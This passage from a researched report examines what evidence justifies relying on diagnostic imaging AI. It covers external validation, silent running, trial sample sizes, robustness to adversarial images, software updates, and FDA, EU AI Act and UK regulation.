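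Explanations are more useful here to auditors, who could review the maps of several hundred cleared examinations and find, for example, that a printed label from one clinic lowers the score. The maps must be faithful for this purpose, but they need not be plausible.

The same records help after a missed cancer. Investigators need to find out whether the image was altered, the patient's anatomy was unusual or the software made an error, since each requires a different fix. They need the image exactly as the software received it, the score it produced and the software version. They can then compute any explanations they want without adding to clinicians' reading time.

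## The evidence that would justify clinical reliance

Records like these help after someone has missed a cancer, but a hospital has to decide in advance whether to rely on the software. Seven kinds of evidence bear on that decision:

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Failure it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test, on other patients from the training hospitals | The model works beyond the images it learned from | Dependence on those hospitals' equipment and habits |
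| External validation, on patients from places that supplied no training data | Accuracy carries over to the places tested | Faults in the live supply of images |
| Stress and attack tests | The model withstands the faults and attacks tried | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Reader study | Clinicians decide better with the software on a chosen set of cases | Behaviour in routine work, where disease is rare |
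| Silent running in a hospital | The software works on current patients and systems | How clinicians respond to its output |
| Randomised trial | Using the software changes care or outcomes | Rare failures and the faults of later versions |
| Monitoring after release | Performance has not visibly drifted | Errors that have not yet come to light |

### Tests on stored images

In an internal test, developers use patients held back from training but drawn from the same hospitals, so a model that has learned to use a local label or scanner setting still scores well. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested an interpretable model and several conventional ones, all trained on the same images, on mammograms from Emory University and the company iCAD. Every model, including the interpretable one, did worse than before, and the AUC for cancer fell by an average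 of 0.12.

The size of the performance drop at outside hospitals is hard to predict. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, compared internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, but results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists an MRI model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at an outside hospital, and a handwriting and movement model whose balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages missing from its training data. One good external result is therefore weak evidence that a model will work at the next hospital. A buyer should ask how many sites the developer tested the model at, and whether any of them has the same scanners and similar patients to the buyer's own hospital.

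External validation uses images that have already been collected and cleaned, and stress tests add difficult ones. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says developers should test software on "adversarial inputs" before live use, and gives severe metal artefacts and unfamiliar anatomy as examples. These are hard cases rather than attacks, because nobody has searched for the most damaging change to the images. A developer could therefore pass this test and truthfully report success on "adversarial inputs" without running an attack such as PGD.

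Real attack tests cover only the attacks that somebody has tried. Roth's detector looked almost perfect until researchers designed an attack against it.

### Tests with clinicians and current patients

A reader study can measure how often clinicians follow right and wrong suggestions, but its results depend on which cases the researchers pick. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* gave 26 radiologists and an AI model ten mock specialist examinations, using 300 X-rays. All the radiologists had recently passed the real examination, yet on average they passed only four of the ten mock ones. The researchers concluded that their cases were almost certainly harder than the real ones. A sensitivity of 80% in such a study could correspond to 90% in a clinic, or to less than 80% if the clinic's difficult cases are of a different kind.

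In silent running, also called shadow mode, the software reads live images but clinicians do not see its output. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but only 0.50 in silent running. If the hospital had gone straight to live use, doctors would have received predictions no better than guessing. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

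*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation that hid the AI's output, partly to rule out automation bias, so it could not measure that bias. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that no formal guidance exists for silent evaluations like this one, so hospitals have little help in designing them.

A randomised trial such as MASAI shows what happens when clinicians use the software, but even a very large trial can miss a rare fault. A fault that harms one woman in 50,000 would have about a one in three chance of never appearing among the roughly 53,000 women in MASAI's AI group. In Britain's screening programme, the same fault would harm about 42 women a year.

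Monitoring covers far more patients than a trial, but it detects missed disease late. In LungIMPACT, the NHS trial of chest X-ray prioritisation, the median time to a cancer diagnosis was 38 days when both the software and the radiologist had judged the X-ray abnormal and, according to UCLH, 177 days when both had judged it normal. A hospital's monthly count of missed cancers therefore partly reflects how the software performed six months earlier.

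### How many cases are enough

Suppose that software has cleared n examinations and follow-up finds no missed disease among them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no failures in n cases drops to 5% when the failure rate p is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. A result of no failures therefore gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate. With no failures in 300 cases, the rate could still be 1 in 100. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs 30,000 cases without a failure. A single failure among the 30,000 raises the bound to about 1 in 6,300.

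Estimating sensitivity takes many patients for another reason, which is that only the ill ones count. The number needed is

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

where s is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 80% and an error of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246 cancers. If screening meets six cancers per 1,000 women, 246 cancers means about 41,000 women.

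| Aim, for a sensitivity of about 80% | Cancers | Women screened |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points | 246 | 41,000 |
| Within 5 points for each of four scanner brands | 984 | 164,000 |
| Within 2 points | 1,537 | about 256,000 |

Developers can take 246 known cancers from an archive instead of screening 41,000 women. But an archive contains only cancers that somebody eventually found, and developers still need healthy women to measure false alarms.

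Many studies are much smaller than this. The median study in the 2022 radiology review had 460 patients. If a fifth of them were ill, a sensitivity of 80% would be uncertain by about 8 points either way. If the software made no errors on those 460 patients, its failure rate could still be 1 in 150.

Measuring over-reliance takes an especially large number of readings. If clinicians follow about 20% of wrong suggestions, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points takes 246 readings in which the software was wrong. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, that requires 4,920 readings in all, and more in practice because readings by the same person tend to resemble each other. Researchers usually add extra wrong suggestions to save time, but this may make the readers more suspicious than they would be at work.

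### Why these figures do not cover attacks

All these formulas assume that future cases will arrive the same way as the test cases. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing the case. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 protects well against chance errors, but an attacker who can search through millions of possible changes needs only one that works.

A hospital could test the earlier linear model on 30,000 noisy images and record no failures, even though a deliberate change the same size as the noise flips the model's answer.

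*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studied the problem with data simple enough to analyse exactly. Each point lies on one of two high-dimensional spheres, one inside the other, and a network has to tell which sphere the point is on. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) recounts that one network made no errors on 20 million random points. By the rule above, its failure rate is below about 1 in 6.7 million. Yet for several networks trained on these spheres, most correctly classified points lay close to a misclassified one.

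Geometry explains how both can be true. Suppose that a network classifies points on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and is wrong only inside one cap that covers one ten-millionth of the surface. Each coordinate of a random point typically differs from 0 by only 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap that small starts 5.2 times as far from the centre, at about 0.23. Half of all points on the sphere therefore lie within about 0.23 of an error, although two random points are typically 1.4 apart. If the errors covered the same share of the sphere in any other shape, at least as many points would lie that close to one.

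Radiographs do not lie on a sphere, so these distances do not apply to them. *Adversarial Spheres* hypothesizes that similar geometry explains why networks fail on real images, but they may also fail for other reasons, such as relying on faint patterns. The example still shows that a very low error rate on ordinary cases does not imply safety from attack.

### What can stand in for a failure rate

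An attack test supports a claim only about the attackers it imitates, so the reported result should describe them. A useful statement might read: "An outside team with the model's weights and four weeks to work could change each pixel by up to 0.005. These changes caused the software to clear 12 of 500 mammograms with cancer." Each detail matters to a hospital, including that the errors were missed cancers rather than false alarms. If the team had failed on all 500, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence limit of 3/500, or 0.6%, for that attack's success rate on similar images, but a better attack could still succeed more often.

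A certificate covers every attack within its distance, including ones that nobody has invented. If 900 of 1,000 test images are both correctly classified and certified, no change within that distance can push accuracy on the test set below 90%. The hospital can then use ordinary statistics, because it can treat "correct and certified" as a property of randomly chosen patients. For randomised smoothing, however, the certified distance is currently too short to cover many invisible changes.

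Access controls reduce the number of people who can attempt an attack. Security tests can show whether they work, for instance by checking whether hired intruders can change an image in the archive without setting off an alarm. Radiology guidance covers security only briefly. Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, reviewed 16 guidance documents. One was a cybersecurity checklist, which received the lowest overall rating, 4 out of 7.

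An insurer could check for altered images from a clinic that is authorized to send images by repeating the imaging for a random 5% of claims, which the clinic could not predict. A clinic that submitted 60 altered images would then have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of avoiding every check.

### Non-inferiority trials and their margins

Software that saves work does not have to find more disease than radiologists, but it should not find much less. A trial that detects no significant difference does not show that the software meets this standard, because a small trial will usually miss a real difference. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers set a margin in advance, the largest loss in detection they will accept. The trial succeeds only if the confidence interval rules out a larger loss.

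MASAI's non-inferiority margin, a 20% increase in interval cancers, would mean about 35 more per 100,000 women. Whether a 44% cut in screen reading justifies that risk is a value judgement, and women invited for screening have as much reason as radiologists to take part in it.

Statistics can rule out margins that are too generous. In the Dutch screening programme, the first readers alone found 71% of the cancers and both readers found 81%. If software replaced the second reader and the trial accepted a loss of 10 percentage points in sensitivity, a program that never flagged anything could pass. A common convention is to preserve at least half of what the existing method adds, which here gives a margin of about 5 points.

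Narrow margins are expensive. If both methods have a sensitivity of 80%, the number of cancers needed in each group is

n = 2 × s(1 − s) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / margin²

where 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of success if the methods really are equal. A margin of 5 points requires about 1,000 cancers per group, or 167,000 women at six cancers per 1,000. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers. Sponsors therefore have a reason to choose a wide one, and should publish it with its justification before the trial starts.

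Careless conduct can also help a non-inferiority trial succeed. If radiologists in the AI group ignore the software, the two groups will get similar results, and the software will look harmless without having been used. Such a trial should report how often radiologists followed the software.

### Accuracy, workload and patient outcome

Each of these endpoints can improve while the others stay the same. LungIMPACT shows how an improvement can disappear between one step and the next. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, report most of these figures, and UCLH gives the reporting times:

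| Median time | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the X-ray report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

The software brought reports forward by 13 hours, so it could have brought diagnosis forward by about half a day at most. The confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so the trial could not have detected such a small gain. But a gain of half a day in 46 days would hardly matter to a patient. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use this kind of prioritisation for X-rays requested by UK general practitioners.

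The trial varied only the order of the queue, and staff in both groups had access to the software, so the result does not show that the software is useless. Experts reviewed the disagreements between the software and the radiologists' reports and identified findings that called for action in 6,750, about a quarter. In 53 patients who turned out to have cancer, the software had flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report had not mentioned an abnormality. These patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis. A trial of the software as a second check on normal reports might therefore show a benefit that the trial of prioritisation could not.

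*AI as an intervention* argues that developers should choose a model's task based on the patient outcome they want to improve. That is sound advice for software meant to help patients directly. When the aim is to save staff time, workload can reasonably be the main endpoint if the trial also includes a non-inferiority test for harm.

### Matching the evidence to the role

The less human checking remains, the more evidence a hospital needs. These requirements build on one another:

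| Role | Evidence before use | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Worklist tool | External validation, silent running at the hospital, records of waiting times | Sick patients whom the software ranks low do not wait dangerously longer |
| Second reader | The above, a reader study and a randomised non-inferiority trial | Missed cancers stay within a margin based on what a human second reader adds |
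| Autonomous reader | The above, attack tests aimed at false all-clears, security tests and long follow-up of cleared patients | Missed disease stays below a stated rate, and altered or unfamiliar images go to a person |

A worklist tool doesn't need a randomised trial for safety if somebody still reads every image promptly, but it needs one if the seller claims that patients will benefit, as LungIMPACT illustrates. Attack tests also matter less for these tools, because a hospital can limit the delay from a successful attack by setting a maximum wait for every image.

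Requiring a separate trial of every second-reader product would be slow and expensive. A reasonable compromise is to run large trials with several products, as EDITH does, and keep the images. A new product could then be tested on the same images to show that its decisions fall within the same margin. It would still need a reader study, because radiologists may respond differently to the way it presents its findings.

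Relying on an autonomous reader requires direct evidence about the patients whom no radiologist would check. Suppose a programme wants to show that the software misses fewer than one cancer in 5,000 cleared mammograms, and the true rate is half that. It would expect about six misses in 60,000 cleared mammograms, which would put the upper limit for the true rate just under 1 in 5,000. If the software clears 70% of mammograms, the programme would have to screen about 86,000 women and follow them for two or three years. Radiologists should read all the mammograms during that period, so that no woman depends on the software alone while its miss rate is still being tested.

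The table does not list explanations as a requirement, because a hospital can rely on software without them if the other evidence is strong. A manufacturer that claims its explanations help clinicians catch errors has to show this in the reader study.

### When the software changes

Evidence from testing one version of a diagnostic system applies only to that version. For example, an old version might find 900 of 1,000 stored cancer cases and an update 910. The update may have found 60 that the old version missed and missed 50 that the old version found. Overall sensitivity has risen, but a radiologist who has learned where the old version tends to fail is now less prepared for the new version's mistakes.

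The developer can repeat the tests on stored images within days. Attack tests need new attacks because the update has changed the model's gradients. Images designed to fool the old version may fail against the new one even if it is no more robust. Explanations also need retesting, because retraining can change a network's explanation maps even if its architecture stays the same.

Nobody can repeat a trial for every update. MASAI's main results appeared more than three years after its last women joined, and a manufacturer could release several versions in that time. The manufacturer can instead run the old and new versions on the trial's stored images. If they reach the same decision on all 3,000 images in a sample, they probably disagree on fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar images, and the trial remains good evidence for the new version. If they often disagree, the hospital should go back to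 silent running.

Small losses can also accumulate. If each update is allowed to be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, three updates can lower sensitivity by 6 points and still pass every test. To avoid this, developers should compare each update with the version used in the trial.

Trial reports often omit the information needed for such a comparison. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 trials and found that they consistently under-reported certain details, including the algorithm's version.

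### What reporting standards ask for

Reporting standards are checklists of what a published study should disclose. Four apply to diagnostic AI, depending on the kind of study:

| Standard | Kind of study | Relevant requirements |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Development or testing of a prediction model | Sample size, differences between hospitals, model updates, handling of poor-quality inputs |
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy | Complete reporting of how an AI test performs against a reference standard |
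| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale use with patients | Errors and malfunctions, changes to the software, how often and why clinicians disagreed with it |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trial | Software version, handling of poor-quality inputs, analysis of errors, how the output affected decisions |

*Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the protocol for STARD-AI, explains that the guideline was needed because researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without any AI-specific guideline.

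CONSORT-AI comes closest to dealing with attacks. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, which sets out its 14 new items, warns that invisible changes to a medical image may completely alter the software's answer. Yet the resulting item only requires researchers to describe any analysis of the software's errors or justify not having done one, so a trial can comply without testing any attacks. CONSORT-AI also treats a heat map as a possible output, so researchers must specify that they showed one, but they don't have to test whether it was faithful.

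Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 main items, none of which covers attack tests or an evaluation of explanations. They do ask researchers to report differences between hospitals, which are relevant to distribution shift. They prefer the word "evaluation" because, they insist, there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model". The experts who developed DECIDE-AI discussed an item on interpretability but left it out, partly because there was no generally accepted way to measure interpretability.

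CLAIM, a checklist for studies of medical imaging, includes robustness analysis and explainability methods, but researchers often ignore those items. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* applied CLAIM to studies of software for detecting bone loss around dental implants. The studies met 73% of the items on average, but only one described an explainability method, few reported robustness analyses, and none included external validation.

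Two papers already outline better guidance on explanations. *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis* recommends stability tests, deletion or insertion tests and blinded evaluation by clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* also recommends checking whether explanations improve clinicians' understanding. It argues that a system's ability to recognise unfamiliar images and safely withhold an answer matters more than most of the figures that studies publish.

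A completed checklist shows what researchers did, but not whether they did enough. Ochman and colleagues found that none of the 16 documents they examined covered everything from development to monitoring, so a hospital has to combine several. It could also ask three questions that the checklists leave open: who tried to make this version of the system fail, what those testers were allowed to change, and whether clinicians noticed when the system was wrong.

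## What regulators require and what approved products have shown

Reporting checklists apply only to published studies, but a regulator can keep a product off the market. The United States, the European Union and Britain all require manufacturers to show that diagnostic software performs as they claim. As of December 2026, none of them has a rule in force that specifically requires testing with adversarial examples.

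### Routes to the US market

The FDA regulates diagnostic software as a medical device and has three processes for authorizing its sale. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. De Novo classification is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. A manufacturer whose product resembles one already on the market can file a 510(k), which must show that the two are "substantially equivalent".

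One De Novo decision can open the 510(k) route to a whole group of products. PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* describes how this happened with software that both detects and diagnoses disease. The FDA put this software in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and later products of the same type could use the 510(k) route. Most radiology software now does. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025.

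Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements specific to a type of device. Manufacturers of software that marks or diagnoses disease have to show that readers perform better with it than without it. Manufacturers of triage software have to show that the triage works. Either can usually be shown with stored images, and no general rule requires a randomised trial.

IDx-DR, which reports on diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, had stronger evidence than most approved products. Before the FDA authorised it in 2018, the manufacturer tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. The study was prospective, meaning researchers recruited patients for it instead of using old images, but it measured accuracy in ordinary use and did not test resistance to manipulated photographs.

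### US rules on attacks, explanations and updates

Section 524B, which Congress added to the device law in 2022, requires manufacturers of software that can connect to the internet to show "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are cybersecure, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device select updates guidance*. The FDA's latest final guidance on the subject, published in February 2026, covers secure design, labelling and the documents an application should contain.

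These rules help against intruders, but much less against a clinic that is entitled to send images.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning and "model evasion", which covers adversarial examples, among the threats to these devices. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the draft also recommends performance validation, risk management, steps against bias, and labelling that explains what the AI does and its limits. It does not make a saliency map or an interpretable model a condition of sale.

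Nearly two years later, the guidance is still a draft. The FDA has made finishing it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will contain only recommendations, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer ask for approval of future updates when it first applies. The plan describes the changes, the tests that each must pass and the risks. For example, a company might get permission to retrain its model on images from a new scanner and release the update without a new application, provided that sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 85%.

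Such a plan protects patients only as well as its tests do. If the company in the example leaves out an attack test, it could release an update that is much easier to fool and still comply with the plan.

### When a clinician can check the reasoning

US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its advice. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, and software has to meet all of them:

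1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal such as an ECG.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as reports and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

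The first condition rules out all software that analyzes images, no matter how well its output is explained, so a manufacturer cannot avoid FDA review by adding a heat map.

The fourth condition still matters because it is the nearest thing in US device law to a definition of an adequate explanation. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. For each patient, the software should also flag anything that might affect the advice, such as missing or corrupted data. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition, because the clinician would not have time to review the explanation. These recommendations fit the evidence on explanations fairly well, since they include validation results and warnings about bad inputs instead of a visual explanation. But they do not include evidence from the manufacturer that clinicians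 catch more errors as a result.

The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements for a program that only turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft summary and diagnosis for the radiology report, provided that the draft follows clinical guidelines and a professional reviews and finalises it. A program that drafts part of the report by analysing the image itself, as Aidoc's First Read does, remains a regulated device.

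The exemption can also cover a program that recommends treatment using a summary of an authorised CAD product's output, because the FDA counts that summary as medical information. If someone has altered the image so that the CAD product gives a wrong result, the exempt program will pass on the error, and the FDA will not have reviewed how that program handles it.

The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual for the agency to make such substantial changes without first seeking public comment. The commissioner at the time said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

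### The European Union's two sets of rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs a diagnosis needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The manufacturer must produce a clinical evaluation, which can draw on existing data. The Regulation generally requires new clinical investigations only for implants and devices in the highest-risk class, some of which are exempt. Its requirements for software reliability and security are general and do not mention adversarial examples or explanations of individual results.

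The AI Act of 2024, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists as in force, adds more specific duties for high-risk systems. Three of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 13** requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer has tested, along with known circumstances that could affect them.
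- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output.
- **Article 15** requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples and data poisoning among the attacks that manufacturers must address "where appropriate".

Article 15 is the clearest legal requirement on adversarial examples in the three jurisdictions, but it sets no perturbation budget, list of attacks or minimum robust accuracy. A company could test against only a weak attack and argue that this was appropriate. The technical standards meant to supply these details are late.

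The duty to explain is also loose. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe features that help to explain the output only "where applicable", so a manufacturer can comply without showing a heat map. Article 14 does not require a person to check every result, which allows for software that clears mammograms no person has read. The Act's right to an explanation of certain decisions covers a separate list of uses, such as credit scoring, and excludes most diagnostic devices.

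None of these three articles applies to medical devices yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They will apply to that separate list of uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

The same amendment exempts systems already on the market by August 2028 from these duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Vara's software for clearing mammograms received its certificate in September 2026, so it could stay exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, and these could include software for public hospitals and screening programmes. The exemption may also discourage improvement, because a manufacturer that redesigns an old model to resist attacks could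 bring it under the full Act while competitors' unchanged models stay exempt.

### Britain, and how the regimes compare

Great Britain still relies on device regulations from 2002, which predate today's neural networks, and it accepts many products with a CE mark. The rules require clinical evidence but do not mention adversarial examples or explanations. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. The UK government expects the two systems to become more alike because it thinks the European Commission's proposed changes would bring EU device law broadly closer to current policy in Great Britain.

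| | Names adversarial examples | Requires explanations of individual results | Requires trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Only in draft guidance, as "model evasion" | No | No general duty, but detection and diagnosis software must improve readers' performance |
| EU device rules | No | No | Clinical evaluation, which can use existing data |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 for devices | Yes | No, but users must be able to interpret the output | No |
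| Great Britain | No | No | Clinical evaluation, which can use existing data |

### Evidence behind authorised products

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public summaries of 903 authorised devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, or 56%. They described only 41 of those studies as prospective and 12 as randomised.

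*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) covers 691 devices, many of which must also be in the first audit. Nearly half of the devices' summaries did not give the study design, and 95% did not describe the patients' demographics, which a hospital would need to judge whether the test patients resembled its own.

Figures for external validation are older. In a 2021 *Nature Medicine* audit of 130 devices, Wu and colleagues found no public report of testing at more than one site for 93.

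European manufacturers do not have to publish most of their technical files, so researchers look for journal articles instead. Antonissen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found peer-reviewed evidence for 66% of 173 products with a CE mark, up from 36% of 100 products in an earlier survey by some of the same researchers. However, a single article about accuracy on stored images was enough for a product to count.

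All the US figures cover only what manufacturers and the FDA made public. A company may have run tests that the summary leaves out, so the audits probably understate the evidence that reviewers saw. But unpublished tests are of little use to a hospital choosing a product.

No published audit appears to have counted how many authorised products disclose tests against adversarial attacks. The number is probably very small, since many summaries omit even the study design.

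### What recalls show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of the 950 devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 had been recalled, in 182 events. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

A recall does not always remove a product from hospitals, since the manufacturer can often correct it with a software update. But the early timing of the recalls suggests that testing before sale missed faults that appeared in use. Recalls were also more common among devices with no reported clinical validation. This does not prove that validation would have prevented them, because the two groups of devices differ in other ways, such as the size of the manufacturer and the number of hospitals using the product.

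A low rate of product recalls is weak evidence of safety, because missed cancers are discovered late and someone must then trace them to the software. A low rate also cannot rule out attacks.

### The dispute over lighter rules

In October 2025 the FDA received a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology software, to exempt some radiology software from the 510(k) requirement. The petition covered four types of device, for triage, detection and diagnosis. The company argued that current US policies limit access and are "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", as quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

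According to the company's announcement on Business Wire, the proposal would limit the exemption to manufacturers with at least one relevant 510(k) clearance. They would have to monitor their products after release, train users and give them more information. The special controls, FDA audits and complaint handling would still apply.

Delaying useful software can also harm patients. In the NHS chest X-ray trial, cancer patients whose X-rays only the software had flagged typically waited more than three months for a diagnosis. Where radiologists are scarce, each month without such software may mean more late diagnoses. Supporters of lighter rules can also cite the audits, in which review before sale rarely yielded a prospective study, and argue that close monitoring in real hospitals might produce better evidence.

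Most of the more than 45 comments on the petition opposed it. The RSNA objected that the exemption would go beyond small changes and let entirely new products into clinics without FDA review. It added that prospective trials remain relatively scarce and that most imaging models were trained only on retrospective data. The American College of Radiology (ACR) urged the FDA to ensure safety and effectiveness as it considered the request.

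The FDA denied the request to exempt radiology AI devices on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the agency's concerns as variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release. Carey gives more of the FDA's reasoning. For one type of CAD product, the FDA had first put on hold every application it cleared over several years, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those manufacturers already had an authorised CAD product, so experience had not prevented the problems.

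This is the best available evidence that review before sale catches problems, but the FDA chose the example to defend its own procedure and did not report how many of the problems would have harmed patients. Some may have been gaps in paperwork.

The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. The FDA replied that nobody may know the correct diagnosis until after the software has contributed to a wrong one. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often cannot tell whether an alarm is true or false without a biopsy. The experiments on automation bias support the FDA's reply, because wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

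The refusal was justified for new products because monitoring is slow to find missed disease. The case for lighter rules is much stronger for small updates to a product that has already been through good trials. The FDA made a similar distinction when it suggested that manufacturers use pre-approved change plans to achieve some of the petition's aims.

### Rules still under discussion

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with questions about risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. This approach would suit diagnostic software well, because it would require more evidence for a program that clears X-rays that no radiologist has read than for one that drafts a report for a radiologist to correct. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's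 *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the approach in principle, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

Other proposals would need new laws. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic hospitals build and use themselves, so that it is neither unregulated nor treated as a commercial device (RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*). A senator has released a draft bill that would give the FDA new powers over AI (RAPS's *This Week at FDA*).

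In Europe, the dispute is over whether medical devices should be subject to both the AI Act and medical device law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed that the AI Act should largely stop applying to them directly. The Council and the European Parliament agreed in May 2026 to keep them under the Act, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, had wanted to avoid parallel requirements and now sees the revision of the device rules as the main chance to change the outcome. The Commission can already lift individual AI Act duties where device law gives equivalent protection, and it must publish guidance on the overlap by August 2027. Current device law has no equivalent to the wording on adversarial examples in Article 15 of the AI Act. If a later revision removed medical devices from the Act, that duty would no longer apply to diagnostic software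 unless legislators added it to the device rules.
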